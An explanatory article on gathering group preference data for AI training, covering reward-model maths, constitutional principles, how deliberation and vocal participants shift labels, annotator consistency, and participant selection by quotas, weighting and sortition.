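# Collecting group preference data for AI training: discussion, facilitation and the influence of vocal participants

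## What group preference data is and how it trains a model

Group preference data records what several people want from an AI system. It may include their choices between two replies, their scores for single replies, or written rules for the system to follow. Developers need this data because a language model that has completed only its first stage of training just continues text, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that it tends to reproduce the harmful and biased patterns in its training material. Further training has to correct this. A program can check the answer for some tasks, such as arithmetic, but no program can check how blunt a medical reply should be or whether a chatbot should say which party it favours, so developers ask people.

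AI developers often hire annotators to compare replies on a screen. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Other projects bring people together to talk before they answer. Discussion can correct mistakes and raise objections that nobody would have thought of alone, but it can also let one confident person decide for everybody. How much harm that does depends partly on whether the answers become preference labels or a written constitution.

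### From labels to a reward model

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one model output is better than another, or a score for a single output. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. First, people rank the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people favour and score any output accordingly. Finally, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but need the same labels.

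Suppose a user asks a chatbot which party to vote for. Reply A sets out what each party proposes and declines to choose. Reply B names a party. Ten people compare the two, and seven prefer A. The reward model has to turn seven votes out of ten into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that someone prefers A to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

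Here rA and rB are the rewards for the two replies and exp is the exponential function. Turned around, the formula gives the gap that fits a given share p of people preferring A:

rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.7, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. With p = 0.5, it is ln(1), which is zero. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards would not change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

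Training sets these gaps by minimising a penalty, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. When the two scores are equal, a vote for A pushes the gap up and a vote for B pushes it down by the same amount. With seven votes for A and three for B, the net push is towards A, and it shrinks to zero as the gap reaches the value that corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing A. If the votes split five to five, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at zero.

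If the ten people talk first, one of them might argue at length that a chatbot should answer the question it gets. If two of the seven then change their minds, the group splits evenly, the gap falls from 0.85 to zero, and the labels no longer train the language model to favor A over B. The two may have heard a good argument or given way to someone who would not stop talking, but the labels are the same in both cases. They would also be the same if ten people had tossed coins and landed on five each.

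Discussion can also widen the gap. If the seven supporters of A become nine, the gap rises to about 2.20, and the reward model learns to predict that nine people in ten prefer A, even though three in ten disagreed before the discussion. Something like this happens in like-minded groups. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 citizens of Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from either a liberal city or a conservative one. The main effect was that their views became more extreme.

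A single comparison usually has little effect on a reward model, which learns from thousands of them and generalizes to similar cases. But if a group leans the same way on every question about elections because the same person talks most each time, the reward model can learn that lean.

### From written principles to a model

A constitution is a list of principles that people write or approve and an AI system applies during a model's training. The method dates from *Constitutional AI* (2022). Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted labels for harmlessness without asking a person for each one, so they wrote 16 principles. One was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of replies, they gave a language model one principle, drawn at random, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They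 used those probabilities as labels to train a reward model, and the rest of the training followed RLHF. At an earlier stage, the language model used a separate set of 16 principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies.

In this way, 16 sentences produced 182,831 labelled comparisons, or about 11,400 per sentence if each came up equally often. A persuasive speaker who talks a group out of a sensible view of one pair of replies spoils the labels for that pair, but one who gets a badly worded sentence into the constitution affects every case where the AI system applies it.

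The same leverage makes problems easier to fix. When the researchers trained their models too long, some replies became harsh and others included stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reaction seemed to help, though the researchers based this on their impression of the replies and did not measure it. They also found that drawing on 16 principles gave more robust scores than using the same one for every label. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) examined whether a single principle, such as "do what's best for humanity", could produce a relatively harmless assistant when used for every label.

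However, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that when principles are vague, the language model applying them can decide which ones matter and fill the gaps with its own preferences, so two models may read the same constitution differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy", perhaps without holding any considered view. It also conjectures that different wordings of the same principle, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", may draw different levels of support, and suggests testing this with pairs of equivalent principles.

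Anthropic has since replaced the list of standalone principles with a constitution, published in January 2026, that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Claude uses the document to generate training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible replies. Outside experts commented on the draft. In an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, the company took principles from members of the public.

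Price is one reason to use AI labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and an AI label less than a cent. He still expects human data to keep a place. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but prone to systematic error. This seems sound for people who work separately, since their independent mistakes tend to cancel out. It is less reliable for people who have just spent an hour talking to each other, because if one of them misled the rest, collecting more labels from the same group will not average out the mistake.

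### Deliberation, and who steers it

Deliberation here means discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their views before giving a final answer. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, point out that a person can also deliberate individually, with the help of a book or an expert. They call deliberation collective when several people take part, make a joint decision, and can each change their views by talking with the others.

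A facilitator is the person or software that runs the discussion by setting the order, inviting contributions and keeping time. Konya and colleagues, who call facilitators moderators, also expect them to draw out new ideas, explore the main issues in depth and keep the exchange civil. Facilitators therefore also influence the group's answer, for example by choosing which point deserves another ten minutes.

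Some groups represent only their own members, but a mini-public is a small body of people chosen to resemble a larger population. A citizens' assembly, for example, has around 100 members, chosen by a lottery that keeps the group representative. The members spend between five and thirty days learning about an issue, questioning experts and writing recommendations. Some mini-publics are larger. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes America in One Room, for which 523 Americans travelled to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss five contested areas of policy in small moderated groups.

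Dominance is influence on the group's answer that comes from speaking more, earlier or with higher status, rather than from better reasons or information. It is easy to confuse with talkativeness. In a group of ten, an equal share of the talk is 10%, so someone who produces 35% of the words is a vocal participant, but that person may also be the only one who read the briefing. Word counts alone cannot show whether the others learned something or just gave in. Telling the difference requires knowing at least what everyone thought before the discussion, which is also the starting point for numerical models of influence.

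### Three answers from one group

A discussion group can provide its members' private ratings from before and after the discussion, as well as one agreed answer. Established formats record different parts of this data. Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, polls people before and after they talk, and its organisers treat the change as an estimate of how public opinion would move if the public were well informed. A jury reports its verdict but not the jurors' private opinions.

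The choice matters a lot for a reward model. Suppose the ten people who split evenly between the two replies about voting then have to settle on one, and they choose B.

| What the file holds | Labels | Reward gap that fits (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings before discussion | 7 for A, 3 for B | +0.85 |
| Private ratings after discussion | 5 for A, 5 for B | 0 |
| One agreed answer | 1 for B | Negative, with no fixed size |

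The last row has no definite number because the formula can match a unanimous label only if the gap is infinite. In practice, limits on training and the other comparisons in the dataset keep the gap finite. But the gap has still changed sign, and the label doesn't record that seven people first preferred A.

The example is invented, but each of the differences appears in experiments. Private ratings tend to converge after discussion. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, members rated moral dilemmas privately before and after deliberating, and the spread of their ratings fell significantly. This does not seem to be only for appearances, since anonymous statements of opinion also grew more extreme and more alike in Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010). But discussion does not always shift ratings much. *Impact of discussion on preferences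 elicited in a group setting* followed a panel that rated health states, and reports that discussion changed 16 of 441 responses (3.6%), all of them from seven people.

A group's agreed answer can also differ from its members' private views simply because people agree to things they don't believe. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults faced the trolley dilemma, a puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. When alone, 21.5% of them chose to act, but then agreed to "no action" in the group. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, pairs of people answered a climate question that has a right answer. Their agreed answers were correct 65.0% of the time. When asked afterwards what they would have chosen themselves, the members were correct 52.5% of the time, the same as before they worked together. The sample was too small to rule out chance, and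 questions of fact differ from questions of taste, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a group's answer as its members' opinion.

The closest case to AI training comes from *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), where annotators labelled sentences for hostility to autistic people. Working alone, half of them marked certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic". When they labelled the same sentences as a group, they dropped that middle category and used only "explicitly anti-autistic". Training a model on the group's labels would leave out the distinction that annotators had made when working alone.

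Which of the three to use depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne distinguishes three jobs they may have: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, giving evidence about some fact (which can include what a community believes), or exercising authority as representatives of the population. Someone who wants to know what the public currently thinks needs ratings from before the discussion, while someone who wants an informed public view will prefer ratings from after it. An agreed answer makes most sense where the group has a mandate to decide, and even then the private ratings show how much disagreement the decision hides. A dataset should state which kind it holds, because nobody can tell from a column of As and Bs. It can also hold more than one kind. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that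 the DeliData corpus covers 500 group chats about a logic puzzle, with 1,974 participants, and stores each person's answer from before and after the chat.

### The order of the work

The organisers first choose a format: separate ratings from people who never meet, a written exchange in which participants read and answer one another's text, or a live session. They then choose the participants and decide who sits with whom, because a like-minded group and a mixed group may answer the same question differently. Next they run the session, with a facilitator, time limits and rules for speaking. They have to plan what to record before the session opens, since they can't collect pre-discussion ratings after the discussion. Finally, they turn the record into training data and decide whether to store seven votes for A and three for B as ten labels, as the figure 0.7, or as a single label for A.

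## Choosing between separate ratings, written exchange and live discussion

The choice between separate ratings, a written exchange and a live session depends first on why the developer wants these people's judgements at all.

### What the annotators are for

Coyne describes three jobs for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and explains how each affects recruiting annotators, instructing them, checking their work and combining their answers. He doesn't give rules for when annotators should talk to each other, but most of them follow from his account.

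When annotators extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Discussion does no harm here if it conveys the designers' view to the annotators, so a designer who dominates the chat room is helping the project. Annotators who talk only among themselves may settle on a shared misreading, but the designers can catch it by comparing the labels with their own.

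Annotators who provide evidence may be reporting on a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine. Discussion can help them because one person may know something the others don't, but it also makes their mistakes more alike. Organisers should therefore collect private answers before the discussion.

Other evidence is about what a community believes, such as whether it finds certain song lyrics offensive. A representative group of annotators then serves as an opinion poll, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentage who said yes, not just the majority answer. If the annotators discuss the question first, their answers no longer represent the community, because the rest of the community hasn't had the same discussion.

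Coyne recommends giving annotators authority, like a "mini-legislature", in political controversies such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election. Legislatures debate before they vote, so discussion suits this role better than it suits polling. Coyne also argues that choosing annotators who agree with the designers, training them on the designers' worked examples and overriding their answers all remove the independence that gives them authority. The same objection would apply to a facilitator who works for the developer and steers the group towards the company's view.

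Projects don't always separate these jobs. In early work on RLHF, Anthropic's researchers let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne objects that the channel diluted the annotators' judgements with the researchers' own, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice. He recommends different procedures for different questions. A company might reasonably choose its chatbot's tone and have annotators copy it, use separate ratings to find out what people consider offensive, and ask a representative group to discuss political questions.

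### Many separate ratings are not settled opinions

Separate ratings prevent participants from persuading one another, but they are useful only if people have opinions to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have none. Some answers are non-attitudes, which people give only because the task requires an answer. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Measurement artifacts come from confusing tasks or careless reading. Only the remaining answers reflect genuine preferences, and even these may not be fully formed.

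A single rating can't show which of these it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues ask for the same judgement more than once. An annotator might see the same item again later, the same question in different words, or the same two replies in the opposite order. Researchers can also check whether someone takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. For repeated items, the measure is simple:

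Consistency = items that received the same answer twice / all repeated items

On a 100-point scale, two ratings of the same item might count as matching if they are within 15 points. Someone whose ratings match on 16 of 20 repeated items scores 0.8. If the task is to choose between two replies, someone choosing at random would score about 0.5.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 19.9%. One annotator rated a simple greeting and a polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 35.7%, but this probably overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning and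 one prompt in each deserved a higher rating. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to the same request in different words.

Leaving out the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts in simulated five-person panels. The classification depended on whether a majority rated the prompt above 50 for harm. To measure consistency, the researchers compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter made the panels stricter and didn't just remove random noise.

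This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the stricter panels were right. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will look less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. A developer who drops the less consistent half may mostly be dropping lenient people. Panels made up only of that half also differed from the full pool, on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for panels from the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily avoid it by recruiting people with particular traits.

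Discussion before rating may help people whose views are genuine but unsettled, which the paper suggests "may crystallize with deliberation". However, only one of the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM that the researchers classified was of this type, while 25 were non-attitudes and 14 were constructed preferences. If nobody has an opinion about a greeting, discussion can't uncover one, but it may well create one, which the organisers could then mistake for consensus.

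Discussion seems more promising for constructed preferences. One annotator rated a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A group would probably mention both readings before anyone gave a score. To find out whether this makes ratings more stable, organisers could ask participants to rate the reply again a week or two after the session. The two datasets can't show whether discussion has this effect, because they cover how ratings vary between occasions and wordings but don't compare people who talked with people who didn't.

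The case for discussion is stronger when annotators understand a word differently. If one thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, each can rate consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such problems. A short conversation about a few examples could also reveal some of them.

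Repeats are still worth including in any format because they cost little. At $0.50 per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues advise putting at least 20 other items between an item's two appearances and giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeats.

### What separate ratings do well

The main argument for keeping people apart is that independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* explains that the theory supporting the wisdom of crowds requires estimates to be independent or err in opposite directions, and to be combined well, although some of these conditions can be relaxed. When people see each other's answers and revise their own, the crowd can herd towards a wrong answer.

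Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of getting a factual question right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them always copy whoever speaks first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and the developer will have paid for five labels that give no more information than one.

Most discussions fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average, n ratings are worth this many independent ones:

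n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ratings have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, ten of them give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Hiring more people soon adds little, because at that correlation even a million ratings give less information than five independent ones would.

Discussion can still be better than separate ratings, despite the loss of independence, when annotators learn enough from each other. If it improves every annotator's accuracy from 70% to 90%, the group will be right 90% of the time even if all five then agree on everything. Separating people also doesn't guarantee independence, since they may all misunderstand the same instruction.

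Separate ratings are also cheaper. Chen and Zhang note in *Judgment Sieve* (2023) that methods such as deliberation are expensive, partly because they often require people to work together at the same time. If ten people each take two minutes to compare a pair of replies, they produce 300 labels in an hour of working alone. If they discuss each pair for ten minutes, they get through six pairs in an hour and produce 60 private labels, or six if the organisers keep only the agreed answers.

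### When one rater supplies most of the labels

Even when people rate separately, one annotator can dominate the data by providing more labels than the others. Someone who works quickly and takes every available task can influence a reward model as much as a vocal participant influences a meeting.

Suppose ten annotators compare blunt replies with gentle ones. One always prefers the blunt reply, and the other nine choose it half the time. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, 55% of the labels go to the blunt reply, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.20. If the first annotator supplies 55% of all labels and the others supply 5% each, the blunt reply's share rises to 77.5% and the gap to 1.24, even though no annotator has changed their mind or persuaded another.

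Published datasets differ in how evenly they spread the work among annotators. PluriHarms spreads it very evenly on the items that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. If all 100 annotators had rated both prompts in all seven pairs, they would have produced 700 paired ratings, and they produced 673. PRISM looks less even. Only 19.9% of its near-identical pairs were inconsistent overall, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. If everyone had rated the same number of pairs, the overall figure would have been at least 28%, because half of the annotators were at or above the median. So, assuming that the median covers everyone who rated such a pair, some people must have rated many more pairs than others and been more consistent. These pairs are a small part of PRISM, so they are only weak evidence of how its ratings are spread overall.

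Small teams also concentrate influence. Nine volunteers, randomly assigned to different segments, produced all the labels in *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of language hostile to autistic people. The same can happen in a preference dataset, though *AUTALIC* isn't one. Even if nine people divide the labels equally, each provides about 11% of them, and anyone who works alone on a segment decides all of its labels.

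Organisers can limit the number of labels per person, or give prolific annotators' labels less weight so that each person counts equally. Both require storing an anonymous identifier for the annotator with every label, because without one nobody can tell whether 10,000 labels came from 500 people or from five.

### Equality online and face to face

The best evidence on how the format affects who speaks comes from a randomised trial that the American Institutes for Research ran in 2012 for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The researchers asked participants whether patients and doctors should be free to make any decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Of the participants, 961 joined one of four kinds of discussion and 377 only read the background materials.

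Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, analysed the transcripts and forum posts. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if everyone contributes equally and 1 if one person contributes everything:

G = (N + 1) / (N − 1) − 2 × Σ(Pᵢ × Xᵢ) / (N × (N − 1) × x̄)

N is the number of people, Xᵢ is how much person i contributed, x̄ is the average contribution, and Pᵢ is person i's rank, where 1 is the largest contributor. If one person in a group of ten produces 55% of the words and the others produce 5% each, G is 0.5. The index works for labels too, so G is also 0.5 for the group with the overactive annotator who prefers blunt replies.

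| Format | Time and facilitation | Average attendance | Gini index for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation, in person | One two-hour session, active facilitator | 13.0 | 0.351 |
| Community Deliberation, in person | Two sessions of 2.5 hours, active facilitator | 11.8 | 0.368 |
| Citizens' Panel, in person | 2.5 days, three active facilitators per group | 24.3 | 0.448 |
| Online Deliberative Polling, live voice | Four 75-minute sessions, minimal facilitation by students | 9.5 | 0.439 |
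| Community Deliberation, written forum | The week between the two in-person sessions, posting optional | Same groups as in person | 0.702 |

Showers and colleagues conclude that participation was about as equal in live online voice discussion as in face-to-face discussion. This is true if the comparison is with the whole range of in-person formats, but online voice was close to the least equal of them, the Citizens' Panel, whose groups were more than twice as large. It was significantly less equal than the other two. The online groups also had the least active facilitators of the four live formats, so the medium may not explain the difference. Inequality increased with group size in the Brief Citizens' Deliberation and the Citizens' Panel but not in the online formats. This suggests that online groups may be easier to enlarge without making participation less equal, at least within the trial's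 range of about 7 to 17 people.

Participation was far less equal in the forum than face to face. Much of the difference arose because many people never posted, but even among those who did, the index was 0.467 in the forum and 0.345 for the same people face to face. Those who posted had also spoken more in the room, producing about 10% of the words each compared with 8.5% for those who did not post, so the forum did not mainly help quiet people catch up.

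The forum did slightly better on gender equality. In the room, women contributed fewer words than men (a correlation of −0.135), but among people who posted in the forum, the difference was not significant (−0.080). Showers and colleagues take this as evidence that the forum was more equal, but the two correlations are close, so the evidence is fairly weak. Men and women spoke about equally in most of the trial's formats; the exception was the Brief Citizens' Deliberation, where women said less.

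The results for race were the opposite. White participants contributed more words than others in the live online sessions and, among those who posted, in the forum. Black participants contributed less in the online sessions. Age and education explained only part of the online gap. The in-person part of Community Deliberation showed no such gap, although the Brief Citizens' Deliberation did. Showers and colleagues suspect that weaker facilitation online may be responsible, and they call the finding provisional. Asking participants would not have revealed the problem, because Black participants rated the discussion as more equal than white participants did in every format except the Brief Citizens' Deliberation.

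The forum's score doesn't show that written exchange is inherently unequal. Posting was optional, and the forum was more for asking questions and sharing experiences than for deliberating. No group used only the forum, so the trial can't show how people would have behaved if it had been their only chance to contribute. Requiring one post from everyone, with a word limit, might have produced a very different result. In large collective dialogues, participants also vote on each other's statements, so people who write little still contribute. The Gini index, like other measures based on word counts, doesn't measure influence.

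### When annotators talk to each other

Health policy differs from comparing chatbot replies, but a few researchers have tested discussion among annotators directly. The most detailed account is in Naba Rizvi's dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*. Six annotators of anti-autistic language worked through several rounds of sentences, discussed their disagreements after each round, and helped to redesign the labels. They made finer distinctions alone than in a group.

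The annotators also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. They may not have wanted to look tolerant of prejudice. If so, the group's labels partly reflect what people were willing to say to each other. The same could happen when a group judges whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because calling it harmless may feel riskier than calling it harmful.

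Agreement between annotators rose during the project from about −0.3, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level, and was highest for a simple choice between "anti-autistic" and not. But the annotators were also gaining experience, and the labels changed between rounds, so the improvement can't all be attributed to discussion. Coyne also warns against using agreement to check annotators who represent a population, since their labels should differ if the population disagrees.

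Preference labels usually come from comparisons. Rizvi also found that annotators took twice as long to choose the more ableist of two sentences as to rate sentences on a scale, and that comparisons led to the lowest agreement between pairs of annotators. The six annotators were all English-speaking Westerners, and one was also observing for the research team, so this result can't establish a general rule. But a developer could test both methods on a small sample before assuming that comparisons are easier.

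The discussions were most useful for finding out why people disagreed. Some annotators looked for slurs, some considered who was speaking, and others thought about the harm a sentence might do. All three approaches are reasonable, and separate ratings alone would not have revealed them.

Chen and Zhang developed a procedure for this kind of discovery. People first rate every item separately, in a way that distinguishes their own uncertainty from disagreement with others. If an item is ambiguous, the organisers add context, such as the comment that a post replied to. If people disagree about an item, a new group rates it, discusses it and writes clearer guidelines. On the 10% of items with the most disagreement, these guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% when people judged how similar two words were, and by 11.2% when they judged how toxic online comments were. The smaller effect for toxicity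 makes sense, because clearer guidelines can't remove a difference in values.

Applying the same remedy to every item can increase disagreement. Adding context to all items raised it slightly, by 2.1% for word similarity and 3.5% for toxicity. In a simulation, choosing the remedy item by item reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the items that received one. Across all items, including those that needed no remedy, the improvement was not statistically significant.

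The advantages of this design are that most items need no discussion, and those that do produce written guidance that later annotators can apply alone. But a vocal participant who shapes a guideline, like one who shapes a constitutional principle, affects every item it covers. Because the guideline is written down, other people can at least read it and object.

Other researchers have tested whether discussion makes crowd workers more accurate. In early systems, workers read a written argument from someone who disagreed and then had one chance to reconsider. *Cicero* (2018) replaced this with real-time conversations between pairs of workers who had given different answers. On a task that asked whether a sentence expressed a certain relationship, such as where someone was born, the conversations raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier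 approach. In a conversation, people can address the other person's specific mistake, which a general argument may miss. Working in pairs also limits how many people one persuasive speaker can reach at once.

But these gains come from a task with right answers. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues gave crowd workers both an objective task and a subjective one. They confirmed that deliberation can improve accuracy, but whether a disagreement could be resolved depended on its size, its cause, and how much and how well people deliberated. A short discussion will probably settle a disagreement that arose because one annotator missed a word. But two annotators who disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt with a grieving user may both be right about their own preferences, and pressing them to agree would destroy the information the developer wanted.

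A sensible default is therefore to collect separate ratings first, discuss only the items that divide people, and then collect private ratings again. Organisers can skip the discussion when they only want a poll of current opinion, and they should give it much more time when the group has real authority to decide.

| | Separate ratings | Written exchange | Live session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest. People work at their own pace. | Moderate. Reading takes time, but nobody has to meet. | Highest. Everyone must be present, usually with a facilitator. |
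| Independence | High, unless people share a misunderstanding or confer. | High until people read each other's text, then lower. | Low once talk begins. Private ratings beforehand preserve the original views. |
| Reasons recorded | None, unless the form asks for them. | Most, because the discussion is already text. | Many, but only with a recording or transcript. |
| Route to dominance | Supplying far more labels than others. | Posting more or earlier while others stay silent. | Speaking more, earlier or with higher status, or steering as facilitator. |

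## Selecting participants and putting them into groups

Organisers should decide which population they want to represent before they recruit anyone, whichever format they choose. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot should recommend a political party could ask its own users, every adult in the country, or the people its replies might influence most, such as first-time voters. These populations may give different answers. Organisers also need figures about the chosen population, such as the share of adults over 60, to set quotas and weights.

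### Four ways to recruit

With an open invitation, anyone who hears about the project can join. Purposive sampling seeks out particular people, often members of a community that the AI system will affect. Quota sampling fills a fixed number of places for each age group, gender or other category, usually from people who have already signed up for surveys. Sortition selects people by lottery, normally with quotas as well.

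| Method | Who is likely to be over-represented | What the data can support |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | People with spare time, strong views or a connection to the organisers | A list of arguments and objections, but no estimate of how many people hold them |
| Purposive sampling | The chosen community, by design, and its better-connected members | Claims about what some members of that community need or object to |
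| Quota sample | People who take surveys often | An estimate of public opinion, if survey-takers think like other people of the same age, gender and so on |
| Sortition | People who accept invitations | A similar estimate, plus a claim that the panel has some authority because a lottery chose whom to invite |

vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, illustrates the problem with open invitations. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe its December 2024 workshop on AI regulation, which 44 self-invited people attended. The organisers collected no demographic data, so nobody can work out who was over-represented or correct for it. The workshop could still produce good arguments about regulation, since an argument can be sound even if only one person in the room makes it.

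Purposive sampling selects people from particular groups rather than trying to represent everyone. STELA's sessions with community groups are an example. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that the communities an AI project will affect should judge whether it does good, because adding up everyone's benefits can favour the majority's values and interests. A representative sample of 200 will also include only about two people from a community that makes up 1% of the population, which is too few to show what the community's members disagree about.

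Quotas control only the traits that organisers count. A sample with the right number of women over 60 may still consist of people who enjoy online surveys. Collective Constitutional AI recruited about 1,000 US adults to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, but matching those traits doesn't guarantee the right mix of religions.

A plain lottery doesn't favour any trait, including traits the organisers didn't consider. If everyone accepts, each of n citizens has the same chance, k/n, of joining a panel of k. But *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that such a lottery can leave out a whole demographic group by chance. On a panel of 20, a group that makes up 15% of the population will have no members about 4% of the time. Organisers can prevent this with quotas on single traits or on combinations, such as gender and race.

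### Correcting for who declines

Most people turn down invitations to take part, so participants are partly self-selected even when a lottery decides whom to invite. The Kultur Komitee, a citizens' panel that awards arts grants in the Swiss city of Winterthur, sent letters to 300 people chosen by lottery for its 2023/2024 round, and Yang and Bachmann report that 37 accepted. Of the 35 who attended the final workshop, 22 were women.

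The simplest correction is to make up for different acceptance rates when choosing among the volunteers. If 20% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates accept an invitation, a random draw from the volunteers gives an invited graduate twice an invited non-graduate's chance of joining the panel. Giving each non-graduate volunteer twice a graduate volunteer's chance in the draw evens this out. This balances the panel by education, but it assumes that the non-graduates who accepted think like those who declined, which the organisers usually can't check.

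Organisers who have already collected their data can use weights instead:

Weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If people over 60 make up 25% of the population and 5% of the raters, each older rater gets a weight of 5, and everyone else gets about 0.79. One older rater then counts as much as six younger ones. With 100 raters, five people hold a quarter of the influence, and if one of them is careless or eccentric, the results will show it. The loss of precision is also considerable. For estimating an average, n weighted ratings are worth about this many unweighted ones:

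(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Weighting reduces the effective sample size here by almost half, to about 54. Recruiting more older people would be better, if the organisers can find them.

Weighting also can't correct for how a group's makeup affected its discussion. If the only older person in a group gave way to the others, the organisers can multiply that person's private pre-discussion rating by five, but they can't know what the group would have decided with five older people in it. Discussion groups therefore need the right mix of members from the start.

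### How a sortition algorithm chooses a panel

Organisers usually run sortition in two stages. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), they first invite a large random sample of people, and those willing to take part form a pool. An algorithm then draws the panel from the pool. For the first stage, *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for choosing which towns' residents to invite, and tests them on data from the German Citizens' Assembly on Nutrition.

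*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the second stage should produce a panel that represents the population and ideally give individuals equal chances of selection, but that these aims conflict because different groups volunteer at different rates. If only two of ten volunteers lack a degree and the quotas require two non-graduates, both will always be selected, while the other eight compete for the remaining places.

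Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow. It assigns a probability to whole panels that meet every quota, and one draw then decides the entire panel. A person's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them:

πᵢ = Σ P(S), over all panels S that include person i

Among the lotteries that meet the quotas, LEXIMIN finds the one whose lowest πᵢ is as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on.

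For example, ten people might volunteer for a panel of two that must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person under 40 and one over 40. The pool contains four young graduates, four older non-graduates, one older graduate and one young non-graduate. A young graduate can serve only with an older non-graduate, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 panels. The older graduate can serve only with the young non-graduate, which adds one more. If the organisers pick one of the 17 panels at random, the older graduate has a 1/17 chance of serving, or about 6%, while each young graduate has a 4/17 chance, or about 24%. LEXIMIN would select the panel of the older graduate and the young non-graduate with a probability of 20% and each of the other panels with a probability of 5%, which gives everyone a 20% chance.

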